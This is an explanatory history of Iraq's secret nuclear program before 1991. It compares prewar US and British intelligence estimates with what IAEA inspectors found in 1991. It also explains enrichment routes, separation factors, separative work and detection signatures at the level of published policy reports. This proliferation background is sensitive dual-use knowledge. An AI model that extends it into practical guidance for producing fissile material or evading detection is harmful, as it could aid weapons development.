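# Iraq's Pre-1991 Nuclear Program: What Outside Analysts Missed and What Inspectors Found

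## Uranium enrichment, safeguards and Iraq's nuclear history

For most of the 1980s Iraq worked in secret towards a nuclear bomb, and foreign governments learned how far it had gone only after the Gulf War of early 1991. On 24 April 1991, eight weeks after the fighting stopped, an official of the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) was due to brief a subcommittee of the House of Representatives. The official also chaired the Joint Atomic Energy Intelligence Committee (JAEIC), the interagency body that advised the head of US intelligence on foreign nuclear programs. According to DIA's *Talking points for briefing to House Energy and Commerce Committee* (1991), US intelligence had known of just two nuclear sites in Iraq in 1989 and 1990. Analysts had added several suspect sites during the war, and they believed that Iraq would now not have a bomb made from its own material until "the next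 century". Within six months inspectors had shown that this assessment was wrong. *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992) reports that by 21 October Iraq had admitted to work on three methods of enriching uranium, to nearly 400 tonnes of unreported uranium, and to a site built for weapons development. Its main enrichment plant, still unfinished, was designed to produce 15 to 30 kg of bomb-grade uranium a year. *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (Davis and Kay, 1992), written by two of the inspectors, puts that at one or two bombs' worth.

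### Why the material is the hard part

A nuclear bomb needs fissile material, whose atoms split when a neutron strikes them and release more neutrons, which split further atoms. In practice that means uranium-235 or plutonium-239. Natural uranium is 99.3% uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction, and about 0.7% uranium-235. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Uranium with less than 20% uranium-235 is low-enriched uranium (LEU), and most power reactors run on LEU of 2 to 5%. From 20% upwards it is highly enriched uranium (HEU), and bombs typically use about 90%. Plutonium is made in reactors, where some of the uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. A reprocessing plant then separates the plutonium chemically from the intensely radioactive spent fuel.

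*Technical Aspects of Nuclear Proliferation* (1993), a report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, judged producing highly enriched uranium (HEU) or plutonium to be the most difficult stage of making a bomb. The basic physics of bomb design dates from the 1940s, and much of it is public. A competent team can trust a simple fission design without a nuclear test. The plants that make the material are likely to cost many times as much as the rest of the weapon. A device with too little material gives no significant nuclear explosion. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects civilian nuclear work, treats 25 kg of HEU or 8 kg of plutonium as a "significant quantity".

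Uranium-235 and uranium-238 are hard to separate because they behave almost identically chemically and differ in mass by little more than 1%. Engineers measure a process by its separation factor, which is the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 in the enriched output divided by the same ratio in the waste. The ratio is about 0.007 (0.7 to 99.3) in natural uranium and 9 (90 to 10) at 90% enrichment, so a plant has to multiply it by nearly 1,300. A process with a separation factor of 30 can do this in two or three passes, while one with a factor of 1.004 needs thousands of stages in series.

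More than half the work of enriching uranium to 90% goes into reaching the first 3%. By the Office of Technology Assessment's figures, a kilogram of 90% uranium takes 193 units of separative work, the standard measure of enrichment effort. Making that kilogram from 3% uranium requires about 33 kg of the material, which takes 3.4 units per kilogram to produce, or some 113 units in all. This is why a country with a secret enrichment plant would want low-enriched uranium (LEU) to feed it. *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (Albright, 1997) reports Iraqi estimates that LEU feed would raise the yearly output of each planned electromagnetic plant from 15 kg of weapon-grade uranium to between 40 and 50 kg.

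### Five enrichment routes and the signs they leave

Electromagnetic isotope separation (EMIS) bends a beam of uranium ions in a magnetic field so that the lighter ions land in a separate collector. The United States used it in the Second World War, in machines called calutrons, and later declassified the design. A large EMIS plant uses a lot of electricity and gives off a lot of heat. Its builders have to buy large iron electromagnets, high-voltage power supplies and vacuum systems. Samples taken nearby may contain uranium chlorides. However, ordinary industry uses much of the same equipment, and export controls did not cover the magnets and beam sources before the 1991 Gulf War.

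Uranium hexafluoride is a uranium compound that turns to gas when warmed. Gas centrifuges spin it at very high speed, which pushes the heavier molecules towards the wall, and a scoop draws off the rest. Centrifuge plants are compact and use little power, so they are hard to spot from a distance, although a listener nearby might pick up their sound or radio noise. Purchases of special materials, such as maraging steel, a very strong alloy used for the rotors, are more useful signs.

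Gaseous diffusion pumps the same gas through porous barriers, which the lighter molecules cross slightly more often. Because each barrier separates the molecules so little, the plants are huge and use a correspondingly large amount of power. The Office of Technology Assessment thought commercial-scale plants would be virtually impossible to hide.

Chemical enrichment relies on reactions that very slightly favor one isotope. A Japanese process uses a special resin, and a French one uses solvents. Both need thousands of effective stages, but a single column can hold hundreds, and the equipment is similar to that used in conventional chemical engineering. An order for the resin or the right solvents may be the best clue that a country is using chemical enrichment.

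Laser enrichment uses light tuned so precisely that only uranium-235 responds, for instance by losing an electron, and an electric field can then collect the ionized atoms. The equipment is small and uses little energy, but pulsed lasers give off characteristic electromagnetic signals that sensors might detect at close range. In the early 1990s, even the richest countries had not taken the method beyond small pilot plants.

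The table compares enrichment methods using the Office of Technology Assessment's figures. Power is calculated for a plant that could make roughly 20 kg of 90% enriched uranium a year. The laser row covers the version that uses uranium vapor, and its figures are estimates.

| Route | Separation factor per stage | Stages to reach 90% | Average power (kilowatts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic | 20–40 | 2–3 | 10,000–15,000 |
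| Gas centrifuge | 1.2–1.5 | 40–90 | 50–100 |
| Gaseous diffusion | 1.004–1.0045 | 3,500–4,000 | 1,200 |
| Chemical | 1.001–1.003 | 5,000–16,000 | 75–300 |
| Laser | 5–15 | a few | 50–100 |

Electromagnetic isotope separation (EMIS) uses at least a hundred times as much electricity as centrifuges to produce the same amount of enriched uranium. Its physical signs make it seem a poor choice for a secret program, but its parts were among the easiest to buy without raising suspicion.

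Plutonium production is harder to conceal than a small enrichment plant. Overhead infrared sensors should detect a reactor big enough to make enough plutonium for one bomb a year, unless it is underground or among heavy industry. Reprocessing releases krypton-85, a radioactive gas that instruments may detect from 10 km away or more.

Most of these signs are indirect, so an analyst has to infer the hidden work from them. Other indirect signs include unusual guards around a factory, a sudden drop in publications by a country's physicists, and the recall of scientists from abroad. The Office of Technology Assessment warned that only a few such signs point at all clearly to a weapons program.

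### What Iraq had promised

Iraq had been a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1969. As a member without nuclear weapons, it gave up the right to acquire them and agreed to place all its nuclear material under safeguards, the accounting and inspections by which the IAEA checks that no one diverts declared material to weapons. The treaty allowed Iraq to enrich uranium, as Japan does, but not in a plant it hid from the IAEA.

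Safeguards work like a financial audit. The state keeps records of its nuclear material, and inspectors check them by measuring and counting the material. Seals and cameras cover the time between visits. The aim is to detect the loss of a significant quantity soon enough to matter, and so to deter anyone from diverting material. Uranium ore and yellowcake, the concentrate that mills make from it, fall outside these inspections until a plant converts them into a form fit for fuel or enrichment. In Iraq, IAEA inspectors visited the Tuwaitha Nuclear Research Centre near Baghdad twice a year, where they checked two reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store. The system relied on the state's declarations, and the IAEA did not look for undeclared plants.

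### From the first reactors to the invasion of Kuwait

The Soviet Union supplied Iraq's first reactor, which started up at Tuwaitha in 1967 and later ran at 5 megawatts. France supplied the 800-kilowatt Tammuz-2 reactor and in 1976 sold Iraq a 40-megawatt research reactor, Tammuz-1, better known as Osirak. Britain's Iraq Inquiry records that Iraq bought large quantities of uranium ore from Niger, Portugal and Brazil in the late 1970s, and that by the mid-1980s it could recover enough uranium from its own phosphate mines.

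Iraq has always denied that it meant Osirak for weapons, and the question is still unsettled. Albright reports that Iraqi scientists worked out in 1979 that the reactor could make at most 2 kg of plutonium a year. Unofficial French estimates were about twice that, and Israeli ones about four times. Osirak would have produced one significant quantity every four years on the Iraqi figure and one every year on the Israeli figure. The Wilson Center's *The Israeli Raid Against the Iraqi Reactor* (2021) reports that in July 1979 US diplomats told Italy, which was also supplying nuclear technology, that they strongly believed Iraq was after a nuclear capability. The same year, Iraq's interest in calutrons came to light at CERN, the European physics laboratory in Geneva. Gsponer and Hurni (1995) discuss this episode in detail.

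Israeli aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor on 7 June 1981, shortly before it was to start up. Some argue that the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb, because Iraq lost a $750 million reactor that could have made plutonium and found that it could not replace it. Others argue that the raid spurred the program, relying largely on Jaffar Dhia Jaffar, the physicist who came to lead the secret work. He told inspectors that enrichment could not have gone ahead without the attack, although Iraqi scientists had been studying enrichment before it.

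The raid also set off a dispute inside the IAEA. Israel criticized the agency's record in Iraq, and in September 1982 the US delegation walked out after members voted to reject Israel's credentials. The United States resumed full participation in February 1983.

According to Iraq's own account, it formally turned to secret enrichment in late 1981. A study that year ranked electromagnetic isotope separation (EMIS) first and gaseous diffusion second, and set centrifuges aside as too difficult. The government then created an Office of Studies and Development under Jaffar. He later told Davis and Kay's teams that enrichment also appealed because it would leave Iraq with industry and trained people useful for other things. EMIS experiments began at Tuwaitha in 1982. A parallel project for a secret plutonium reactor lost priority towards the end of the decade.

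In 1987 Iraq hired a Yugoslav firm to build its first EMIS production plant, at Tarmiya on the Tigris north of Baghdad, and decided to build a copy at Ash Sharqat, much further north. The same year the diffusion team broke away from Jaffar's organization and began working on centrifuges, with extensive German help from 1988.

Iraq dates its formal decision to build nuclear weapons to 1988, with the first bomb due in the summer of 1991. The 1988 date is probably a poor guide to when the ambition began. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's record for *Meeting between Saddam Hussein and His Senior Advisors Following the Israeli Attack* (1981) describes Saddam explaining, in October 1981, his reasons for pursuing nuclear weapons. The weapons program had the cover name Petrochemical-3, or PC-3.

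When Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, neither enrichment plant was close to producing HEU. Later that month the leadership ordered a crash program to make a single bomb within six months from the safeguarded HEU fuel of the Tuwaitha reactors. The work was several months behind schedule when the bombing campaign of January 1991 stopped it.

### Resolution 687, the inspectors and the estimators

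The UN Security Council's *Resolution 687* of 3 April 1991 set the terms of the cease-fire. Iraq had to give up all nuclear weapons work, including research, and declare within fifteen days all its weapons-usable material and everything connected with making it. The IAEA was to take sole control of that material, remove it, and destroy or disable the rest. Iraq had a strong reason to comply, because the ban on buying its exports would stay in place until the Council agreed that Iraq had met these terms and the parallel ones on other weapons.

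The resolution gave inspectors much wider access than safeguards had. They could visit the sites Iraq declared and any others that a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), designated. UNSCOM, under the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekéus, ran the inspections of chemical, biological and missile sites itself. The IAEA handled nuclear inspections with UNSCOM's help, and on 15 April its director general, Hans Blix, set up an Action Team to run them. The team began with a leader, three senior professionals and two clerks, and drew its inspectors from IAEA staff and from specialists lent by governments. In its first declaration, which arrived on 18 April, Iraq falsely denied having any weapons-usable material, even though the IAEA had been inspecting its HEU reactor fuel for years.

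Analysts inside national governments had estimated Iraq's progress before the war. In the United States, the Wilson Center lists the CIA, the DIA and the intelligence offices of the Livermore and Los Alamos weapons laboratories among the producers of studies on Iraq and other suspected programs. JAEIC coordinated such work across agencies. The most authoritative product was the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), which gives the US agencies' agreed judgment on a question and allows those that disagree to record a dissent. In Britain, the Joint Intelligence Committee gave ministers regular assessments. Livermore's nuclear intelligence office, Z Division, has released almost none of its work, so accounts of the prewar estimates may overstate the roles of the CIA and the DIA.

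## What Western governments estimated before the inspections

The declassified American estimates of Iraq's nuclear work run from October 1979 to April 1991. Four are public as redacted documents. The wording of the most important one, the National Intelligence Estimate of November 1989, comes from a quotation in talking points that the chairman of the Joint Atomic Energy Intelligence Committee (JAEIC) prepared for Congress in April 1991. They also paraphrase a JAEIC paper of November 1990. Reports about classified estimates by newspapers and outside experts at the time are weaker evidence, and the well-known forecast of a crude bomb in "six months to a year" rests on such reports.

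### 1979 to 1985: reactors and plutonium

In October 1979, when France was still building Osirak and Iraq had no plant of its own that could make bomb material, CIA and DIA analysts completed the Director of Central Intelligence's interagency memorandum, *Iraq's Nuclear Interests, Programs, and Options* (1979). They had "no hard evidence" that Iraq had decided to acquire nuclear weapons, and they warned that their judgments were largely speculative. But they believed Iraq had decided to develop a nuclear industry that needed little outside help, so that it would be able to build weapons later. They based this belief on Iraq's fears of Israel and Iran, its regional ambitions, its stated intent to match Israel, and the kinds of technology it was trying to buy. The Wilson Center's summary of the memorandum is stronger than the original. It says the analysts concluded that the regime was covertly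 seeking a weapons capability, but they wrote that Baghdad might not yet have a fixed plan.

The analysts saw four ways for Iraq to get fissile material. It could divert the HEU that France was due to supply as reactor fuel, build its own plants, divert plutonium from a future power reactor, or obtain material abroad. They expected France to supply at least 23 kg of HEU, enough for one weapon. Iraq would have to break safeguards openly to divert it, but they thought it might then have a bomb that an aircraft could carry as early as 1981, though 1983 or 1984 was more likely. They thought Iraq very unlikely to complete a plutonium production reactor or a centrifuge plant before the late 1980s. They knew that Iraqi scientists were studying laser enrichment in Italy and West Germany. They did not list electromagnetic separation as an option, although Iraq's interest in calutrons came to light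 at CERN the same year.

The analysts thought Iraq's leaders would probably favor a covert, measured research effort that could produce several warheads before anyone discovered it, and would divert the French fuel only as a last resort. They considered an attempt to build weapons unlikely before the late 1980s unless the region changed sharply. They were largely right about Iraq's behavior, since it did pursue a covert program and turned to the reactor fuel only after invading Kuwait.

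The Israeli raid of 1981 removed the shortcut through Osirak. In June 1983 the CIA reviewed what remained, in *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983). Its analysts could see "no identifiable nuclear weapon program" and knew of no group designing a bomb. They did list some purchases and inquiries that might point towards one:

- Iraq was interested in Japanese computers that were more than adequate for weapons design.
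- It had sought two 500-gram containers of very pure calcium, a metal used to turn compounds of uranium or plutonium into metal.
- It had tried to buy a medium-range ballistic missile.

On scale, the CIA judged that the program had still been rudimentary a few months before the raid, and far behind Pakistan's.

The same assessment considers the routes to a bomb, nearly all of which require a reactor. If France rebuilt Osirak, Iraq could load natural uranium into the empty positions in the core, but that would yield only about 1 kg of plutonium a year. Surrounding the core with a blanket of uranium might yield 10 kg. The analysts strongly believed that the IAEA or the French staff would notice. A power reactor could make a few hundred kilograms a year, but secretly diverting plutonium from one was almost impossible, and Iraq was unlikely to finish building one before the early 1990s. A secret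 reactor would need help from Brazil or Spain, and a project of that size would not stay secret for long. The analysts suspected that Iraq was researching laser enrichment, but did not expect it to produce weapon material in the foreseeable future.

Western analysts concluded that Iraq could not make the material for a bomb before the 1990s without significantly more foreign help. Even then, it would need a foreign supplier to provide a large reactor fairly soon. Jaffar's office had already been experimenting with EMIS at Tuwaitha since the previous year. The CIA had noticed that Iraq was paying more attention to secrecy after the raid, but it treated this as part of the physical protection of a program it already knew about.

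The CIA's *Iraq's Nuclear Program* (February 1985) gives a similar picture with a later date. The analysts again lacked firm evidence of Iraq's weapons goals. They took its ten-year search for foreign nuclear help as a sign that it wanted a complete fuel cycle, the chain of plants from uranium ore to the reprocessing of spent fuel. They expected Iraq to first gain experience in the laboratories Italy had built at Tuwaitha, and later seek a reactor and a larger reprocessing plant suited to making plutonium for weapons.

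The CIA counted 414 Iraqis who had trained abroad in sensitive nuclear technologies, 314 in France and 100 in Italy, but thought the workforce could not run advanced plants without outside help. It therefore estimated that Iraq was "at least a decade away" from having facilities that could support weapons development. On that estimate, Iraq would not have the facilities until at least 1995, and would need more time after that to build a bomb.

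In the 1985 assessment, the CIA also predicted that Iraq would continue to observe safeguards, because it depended on foreign technology for almost everything and would not want to lose its suppliers. The forecast of a slow program was based on the same dependence, so both forecasts would fail if Iraq could do more at home than the CIA believed.

### The estimates of 1989

By 1989 the DIA believed that Iraq had a nuclear weapons research and development program, according to *Iraqi Military Developments Through 1992*, a DIA assessment with a 1989 file number. The assessment judges Iraq unlikely to produce a device before the mid to late 1990s, because it lacked the technical expertise and a ready supply of fissile material. The declassified passages do not specify the enrichment route or the size of the effort.

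In NIE 36.2, issued in November, the US agencies estimated that Iraq "probably could develop a nuclear device by the mid-to-late 1990s" if it had foreign technical assistance, according to the DIA talking points that quote it. The State Department's intelligence bureau and the Department of Energy dissented, saying that even with such help Iraq could not develop a device before the late 1990s. The Energy Department owns the American weapons laboratories, so it had the most direct knowledge among the agencies of how to make a bomb.

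The NIE also described an early case, which it called highly unlikely. Iraq might have a weapon in two to four years, between late 1991 and late 1993, if it received substantial foreign assistance and had a secret source of weapon-grade material, so that it did not have to wait for its own plants to produce it.

At that time, they had identified two nuclear sites in Iraq. Tuwaitha had reactors, fuel and chemistry laboratories, and what the JAEIC chairman listed as a possible reprocessing facility. The phosphate complex at Al Qaim made yellowcake.

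New evidence arrived in early 1990, when Western authorities uncovered and stopped Iraqi attempts to get centrifuge parts from German and Swiss suppliers. A sting operation at London's Heathrow airport also exposed an Iraqi effort to obtain capacitors, which store electric charge, of a type well suited to firing a nuclear weapon's detonators. The chairman of the US Joint Atomic Energy Intelligence Committee considered these capacitors the first "direct" evidence that Iraq was designing a bomb, which means the earlier National Intelligence Estimate had none. The estimate of when Iraq would have a bomb did not change. An official of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency told Albright and Hibbs (1991, *Hyping the Iraqi bomb*) that this was because Iraq still lacked too much important know-how and technology.

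### Britain, Israel and the independent experts

Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee assessed the program in September 1990, the month after Iraq invaded Kuwait. According to the Iraq Inquiry, the committee thought that without significant outside help Iraq would need at least three years to set up production of fissile material and another year to accumulate enough for a single device, which meant late 1994 at the earliest. Accumulating enough for three or four weapons would take until at least 1995. The committee assumed that Iraq was using only centrifuges. It repeated the estimate in December, saying it had no intelligence that would change its view.

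This estimate gave the earliest official date by which Iraq could have a bomb made from material it produced itself, and it was the only one that broke the time down into steps. The table compares it with the American estimates. The last column counts from the date each estimate was written.

| Estimate | Weapons program? | Expected route | Earliest date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director of Central Intelligence, October 1979 | No evidence of a decision; Iraq wants the option | Reactor or centrifuges, with French HEU as a last resort | Late 1980s for an attempt to build weapons | About 8–10 |
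| *The Iraqi Nuclear Program*, June 1983 | None identifiable | Plutonium from a foreign-supplied reactor | 1990s for the material | 7 or more |
| CIA, February 1985 | No firm evidence of weapons goals | Plutonium | 1995 for suitable plants | 10 or more |
| NIE 36.2, November 1989 | Not stated in the quoted passage | Not stated in the quoted passage | Mid-to-late 1990s for a device | About 5–10 |
| Joint Intelligence Committee, September 1990 | Possible crash program considered | Centrifuges | Late 1994 for a device | 4 |

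For ten years, American agencies estimated that an Iraqi nuclear capability was most of a decade away. The estimates are only roughly comparable because the agencies were dating different things: an attempt to build a weapon, the nuclear material, the plants, or a device. Still, the estimated date did not move closer before 1989, as it should have when the program advanced through the 1980s.

Israeli estimates are harder to pin down because few official ones are public. Daniel Leshem, a researcher at Israel's Center for Strategic Studies, estimated that Iraq would need five to ten years to complete an enrichment plant that could supply nuclear weapons, according to JTA's *Study claims Iraq will have nuclear warhead in 10 years*. According to Marvin Feuerwerger of the Washington Institute, a think tank, the *Washington Times* reported on 28 November 1990 that a new Special National Intelligence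 Estimate cited Israeli intelligence that Iraq had already assembled a basic weapon. Such estimates are NIEs that the agencies write at short notice. Even if the report was accurate, the citation doesn't show that American analysts accepted the Israeli claim, and JAEIC concluded that same month that Iraq had no workable bomb.

Independent experts mostly gave the same range as Leshem. Gary Milhollin, director of the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, explained the reasoning to the Senate Armed Services Committee on 30 November (Milhollin 1990, *Testimony*). He said Iraq had blueprints and a handful of experimental centrifuges. It would need about a thousand working machines to make one bomb's worth of HEU a year, and getting from the blueprints to a running plant would take five to ten years. Albright and Hibbs also called five to ten years the credible range. They noted that other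 commentators had confused making some centrifuge components with making centrifuges. An official of Urenco, the European enrichment company whose designs had reached Iraq, told them the difference between the two could be about five years.

Five to ten years from 1990 is 1995 to 2000, the same range as the NIE's. This agreement between government and outside analysts was weak evidence that the range was right, because both groups were mainly estimating how long Iraq would take to build a centrifuge plant. Neither estimate accounted for the electromagnetic enrichment plant that Iraq was building at Tarmiya.

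### Reactor fuel and the public claims of autumn 1990

Iraq would not need an enrichment plant to make a bomb from the HEU fuel of its research reactors. JAEIC examined this possibility after the invasion of Kuwait. According to its chairman's paraphrase in the DIA talking points, the committee judged in a November 1990 paper that Iraq was unlikely to have done all the work needed to be sure of a bomb design. Iraq had enough safeguarded material for at least one device and the equipment to recover the HEU from the fuel. The committee concluded that the judgment of NIE 36.2 still stood unless Iraq mounted a crash program, which Iraq had in fact begun that August. The paraphrase gives no date by which such a program could produce a device.

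The British committee had considered the same shortcut in September. It judged that an untested weapon of about 20 kilotons was "conceivable" by the end of 1990 if Iraq diverted the safeguarded fuel, had started reprocessing it to recover the uranium at the time of the invasion, and had well-advanced firing systems and explosives. The committee saw some signs that Saddam might have authorized such a project, but it considered the technical difficulties almost insurmountable in the time available. After the IAEA inspected the fuel in November, the committee reasoned that Iraq had not yet diverted any and moved the earliest conceivable date to the middle of 1991.

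Milhollin told the senators why the fuel would be awkward to use in a bomb. Iraq had about 12.4 kg of French uranium at 93% enrichment and about 10 kg of Soviet uranium at 80%. The French uranium was alloyed with aluminum in thin plates, which chemists would have to dissolve to extract it. They would also need shielding, because the uranium had become radioactive in a reactor. The two batches together were too small for a gun-type bomb, the simple design used at Hiroshima, which fires one piece of uranium into another. Iraq would therefore have to build an implosion bomb, which needs less uranium because it squeezes it with precisely timed explosives. Milhollin saw no clear evidence that Iraq had mastered that design.

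In public, officials largely omitted these conditions. On 22 November, Thanksgiving Day, President George H. W. Bush told American troops in Saudi Arabia that anyone who measured Saddam's nuclear timetable "in years" might be seriously underestimating the threat, and that each passing day brought Iraq a step closer to a nuclear arsenal. That weekend his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, said that waiting for the trade embargo to work raised the possibility of facing a nuclear-armed Iraq. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney called an Iraqi bomb "only a matter of time". He based the short timetable on the French uranium, saying that Saddam could produce a crude device in a year or less if he took it. Albright and Hibbs report that Scowcroft and Cheney acknowledged there was no new evidence behind the president's warning, which came from a worst-case assessment of what Iraq could do with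 the safeguarded fuel.

The figure of "six months to a year" comes from press accounts of the Special National Intelligence Estimate. Milhollin said officials had "reportedly" predicted that Iraq could build a crude device in as little as that time under a crash program. A postwar newspaper article, *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program*, similarly reported that analysts had thought one crude device possible in under a year, but had put Iraq five to ten years from being able to produce more. The short and long forecasts of 1990 were therefore compatible, since the short one was for a single bomb made from imported fuel and the long one was for bombs made from material that Iraq would enrich itself. People who heard only the president's speech could not tell which forecast he meant.

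Albright and Hibbs suspected that the warning was politically motivated. Two days earlier, a CBS/*New York Times* poll had found that most Americans would not support a war to protect access to oil but would support one to keep Iraq from getting the bomb. The timing is suggestive, but JAEIC was writing its paper on diversion that same autumn because of concerns that followed the invasion, so officials had a more ordinary reason to have the subject in mind. Albright and Hibbs, writing only a few months later, did not have the JAEIC paper. Their complaint that the public heard a worst case without the conditions it depended on is better supported.

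On 27 November Deputy Secretary of State Lawrence Eagleburger went further and spoke of "substantial, unsafeguarded nuclear activity" in Iraq. Milhollin was unsure whether this referred to Iraq's enrichment work or a secret purchase of bomb material, and urged the administration to publish its evidence or stop hinting. According to Albright and Hibbs, Eagleburger had suggested that Iraq had a hidden stock of HEU from abroad, but withdrew the suggestion a day later. Milhollin told the senators that, on the evidence public by then, there was no real short-term risk of an Iraqi bomb. He thought the long-term risk was serious and doubted that the embargo alone would stop the program.

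Another witness at the same hearing, the defense consultant William Graham, wanted to reverse the burden of proof. Instead of demanding proof that Iraq had done the design and testing work, he argued, people should ask why Saddam would not have done it. Albright and Hibbs objected that this made rumors easier to believe, and they had plenty of examples from the press:

- The *New York Times* columnist William Safire wrote that Iraq was enriching uranium with 26 centrifuges. American officials who followed the program had seen no intelligence that Iraq had any working ones, and assumed that Israeli officials had started the story.
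- The CBS program *60 Minutes* identified a site in northern Iraq as a uranium mine and implied that ore was what Iraq lacked, though it had held hundreds of tons of yellowcake for years.
- On 16 December the London *Sunday Times* reported that Iraq was mass-producing centrifuges and had linked some into an enrichment cascade at Tuwaitha, where IAEA inspectors regularly worked. Nobody could substantiate it. Six days later the *New York Times* put Iraq a decade away from being able to make nuclear weapons.

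### From the air war to April 1991

In his address as the bombing began in January 1991, reproduced by The History Place, Bush said that the United States was determined to "knock out Saddam Hussein's nuclear bomb potential". On 18 January the CIA, the DIA and the Joint Chiefs of Staff briefed the Senate Intelligence Committee on the first attacks. Albright and Hibbs report that the committee's chairman, David Boren, came away believing that the government had seriously overestimated Iraq's nuclear capability before the war. At that point, almost four months before the IAEA Action Team's first inspection in May 1991, the best-informed skeptics were worried that Iraq's capability was being exaggerated.

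The list of suspected sites grew during the war. A JAEIC report on bomb damage, issued on 14 February, added several places outside Tuwaitha. The DIA talking points name two high-explosive test areas, at Al Qa Qaa and Al Hadre, and three other sites that analysts labeled the Baghdad Suspect Research Center, the Mosul Unidentified Production Facility and the Samarra Suspect Centrifuge Production Facility. The labels show how little the analysts could say about what went on inside. The talking points do not name Tarmiya or Ash Sharqat, the two sites Iraq had chosen for its EMIS plants.

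For the congressional briefing on 24 April, the JAEIC chairman combined the damage reports with the earlier estimates. The agencies did not know where the safeguarded reactor fuel was. But bombing had destroyed or severely damaged every known facility for recovering its HEU, so they believed Iraq could not make a bomb in the near term. Its longer-term prospects would depend on its priorities after the war. The agencies estimated that Iraq could not make a device from its own material until the next century. They reached that date by taking the prewar timetable and adding a delay for the damage to the plants they knew about.

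## How inspectors uncovered the program, 1991 to 1997

The first inspection team flew to Baghdad on 14 May 1991, three weeks after the congressional briefing. Governments had given the IAEA Action Team edited intelligence about a suspected centrifuge program, and Thorne, who led a later mission, lists tracing that program among the first team's main aims. The team also had to find the HEU reactor fuel, in case Iraq had hidden it during the war, but its aims did not include investigating electromagnetic separation.

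### Tuwaitha and Tarmiya in May 1991

The fuel was easy to find. Iraqi staff had moved the irradiated HEU out of Tuwaitha at the height of the bombing and buried it in pits on farmland. They showed the inspectors the pits and helped them measure what was inside.

The rest of Tuwaitha was much less informative. Bombs had hit every important building dead center, and Iraqi crews had then stripped the ruins of equipment and records. In one area inspectors could tell that the crews had kept wrecking buildings after the bombing and had spread rubble from elsewhere over the ground. The IAEA's *Rapport global sur les deux premières inspections des capacités nucléaires de l'Iraq* (1991) singles out Building 80, where Iraq said its scientists had worked on plasma physics, ion sources and magnets. Its power supply was 7.4 megawatts, far more than that work seemed to need, and the crews had torn out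 even its heavily reinforced concrete floor. Ion sources and magnets are two of the main parts of a separator, so Iraq's description was closer to the truth than it looked. But the only items from the laboratory that the first team could examine on the spot were two magnets on a heap of rubble.

On 20 May the inspectors visited Tarmiya, which Iraq had declared as a transformer factory. A trade-press report, summarized in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Iraqi Nuclear Abstracts*, dates the visit to 24 May and attributes it to information from a defector. The IAEA's dates rule out 24 May, because the first inspection had ended by then. Davis and Kay place the defection during the team's stay in Iraq, so the tip probably came too late to have prompted the visit.

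During the war, analysts had thought that Tarmiya might make centrifuges or missiles. Inspectors at the site ruled out both. They found an enormous electricity supply, with rows of identical distribution cabinets, next to buildings equipped for large-scale chemistry. The biggest hall, Building 33, measured about 80 by 120 meters and drew its power from 132 one-megawatt transformers in two annexes. The site had no air defenses or rings of fencing, but the inspectors later learned that the military had closed off the whole surrounding area.

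After the visit, inspectors had good reason to think that Iraq was lying about the transformers, but they had not learned what had stood in the empty halls. According to Thorne, the team went home with many more questions than it had arrived with.

### The defector, the discs and the calutron veterans

While the first team was still in Iraq, an Iraqi fled the country and told American officials about working as an electrical engineer on a huge EMIS project. The engineer named four secret sites and said that much of the program had survived the bombing. Davis and Kay write that this testimony made it much easier to work out what the big plants were for. It identified the process, which nobody could have determined from a stripped building.

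The engineer who defected was far less reliable on quantities, claiming that the separators had made 40 kg of weapon-grade uranium. American officials accepted the account of the method but thought the true figure was 1 to 5 kg. Iraq later told inspectors that Tarmiya had made less than a gram of uranium enriched above 10%. The engineer had worked on the electrical systems and may not have known what the separators produced.

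Without other evidence, officials could have dismissed the whole story, as they had rightly dismissed several rumors in late 1990. In June 1991 a Western expert was still telling the trade newsletter *Nucleonics Week* that American satellites had detected none of the signs of a large calutron plant.

But by then reconnaissance aircraft or satellites had photographed Iraqi crews digging up disc-shaped objects outside Tuwaitha and taking them away, just after the first team left. Through May and early June, the crews repeatedly buried, uncovered and moved such objects near Tuwaitha and Tarmiya. Davis and Kay count more than 20 discs on trucks, and another 50 to 80 trucks carrying boxed equipment under tarpaulins. An analyst could see that the discs were large, heavy and important enough to hide. Only the engineer's story gave reason to suspect that they were pole pieces, the massive iron faces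 between which a separator's magnetic field runs.

The analysts also needed help from Americans who had worked on calutrons in the 1940s, since the United States had given up the process more than forty years earlier. Thorne reports that these veterans studied photographs of the Tarmiya buildings from the first inspection. Another account, in which one of them recognized the discs themselves as separator magnets, is unconfirmed. It does not appear in Thorne, in Davis and Kay, or in the IAEA's report on the two inspections.

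According to a second unconfirmed story, laboratories found signs of enrichment in uranium particles on the clothing of foreigners whom Iraq had held hostage at Tuwaitha after invading Kuwait. Such particles could, in principle, reveal enrichment. The IAEA reported that uranium unusually low in uranium-235 would be a first sign of electromagnetic separation, because the other process that might leave it, large-scale laser enrichment, was not plausible for Iraq. However, none of the inspectors' accounts mentions the clothing.

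Iraq freed its foreign hostages in December 1990, yet five months later the Action Team set out to look for centrifuges. If a laboratory did have such a result by then, the result either did not reach the people planning the inspection or did not convince them.

### The chase of June 1991

The second inspection ran from 22 June to 3 July. The 18 inspectors came from eight countries, and their main task was to find the discs. Maurizio Zifferero, the head of the Action Team, led them until 26 June, when David Kay took over.

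Intelligence had placed the equipment at a military camp at Abu Gharaib, west of Baghdad. On 23 June Iraqi guards refused to let the team in. The inspectors photographed crates through the fence, and heard heavy machinery starting up as they drove around the outside to take more pictures. The IAEA's list of visits includes another on 25 June, and the *Washington Post* reported at the time that the guards turned the team away again that day. Davis and Kay omit this visit, but write that the team got in on 26 June, after protests from the UN, and found the camp empty.

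Between these attempts, on 24 June, inspectors went back to Tarmiya. They now knew what to look for, and the same buildings were much easier to interpret:

- Building 33 had no equipment for shaping metal or winding coils, which a transformer factory would need. It did have heavy overhead cranes, purified and chilled water, and two raised platforms 60 meters long with connections for about a hundred separators.
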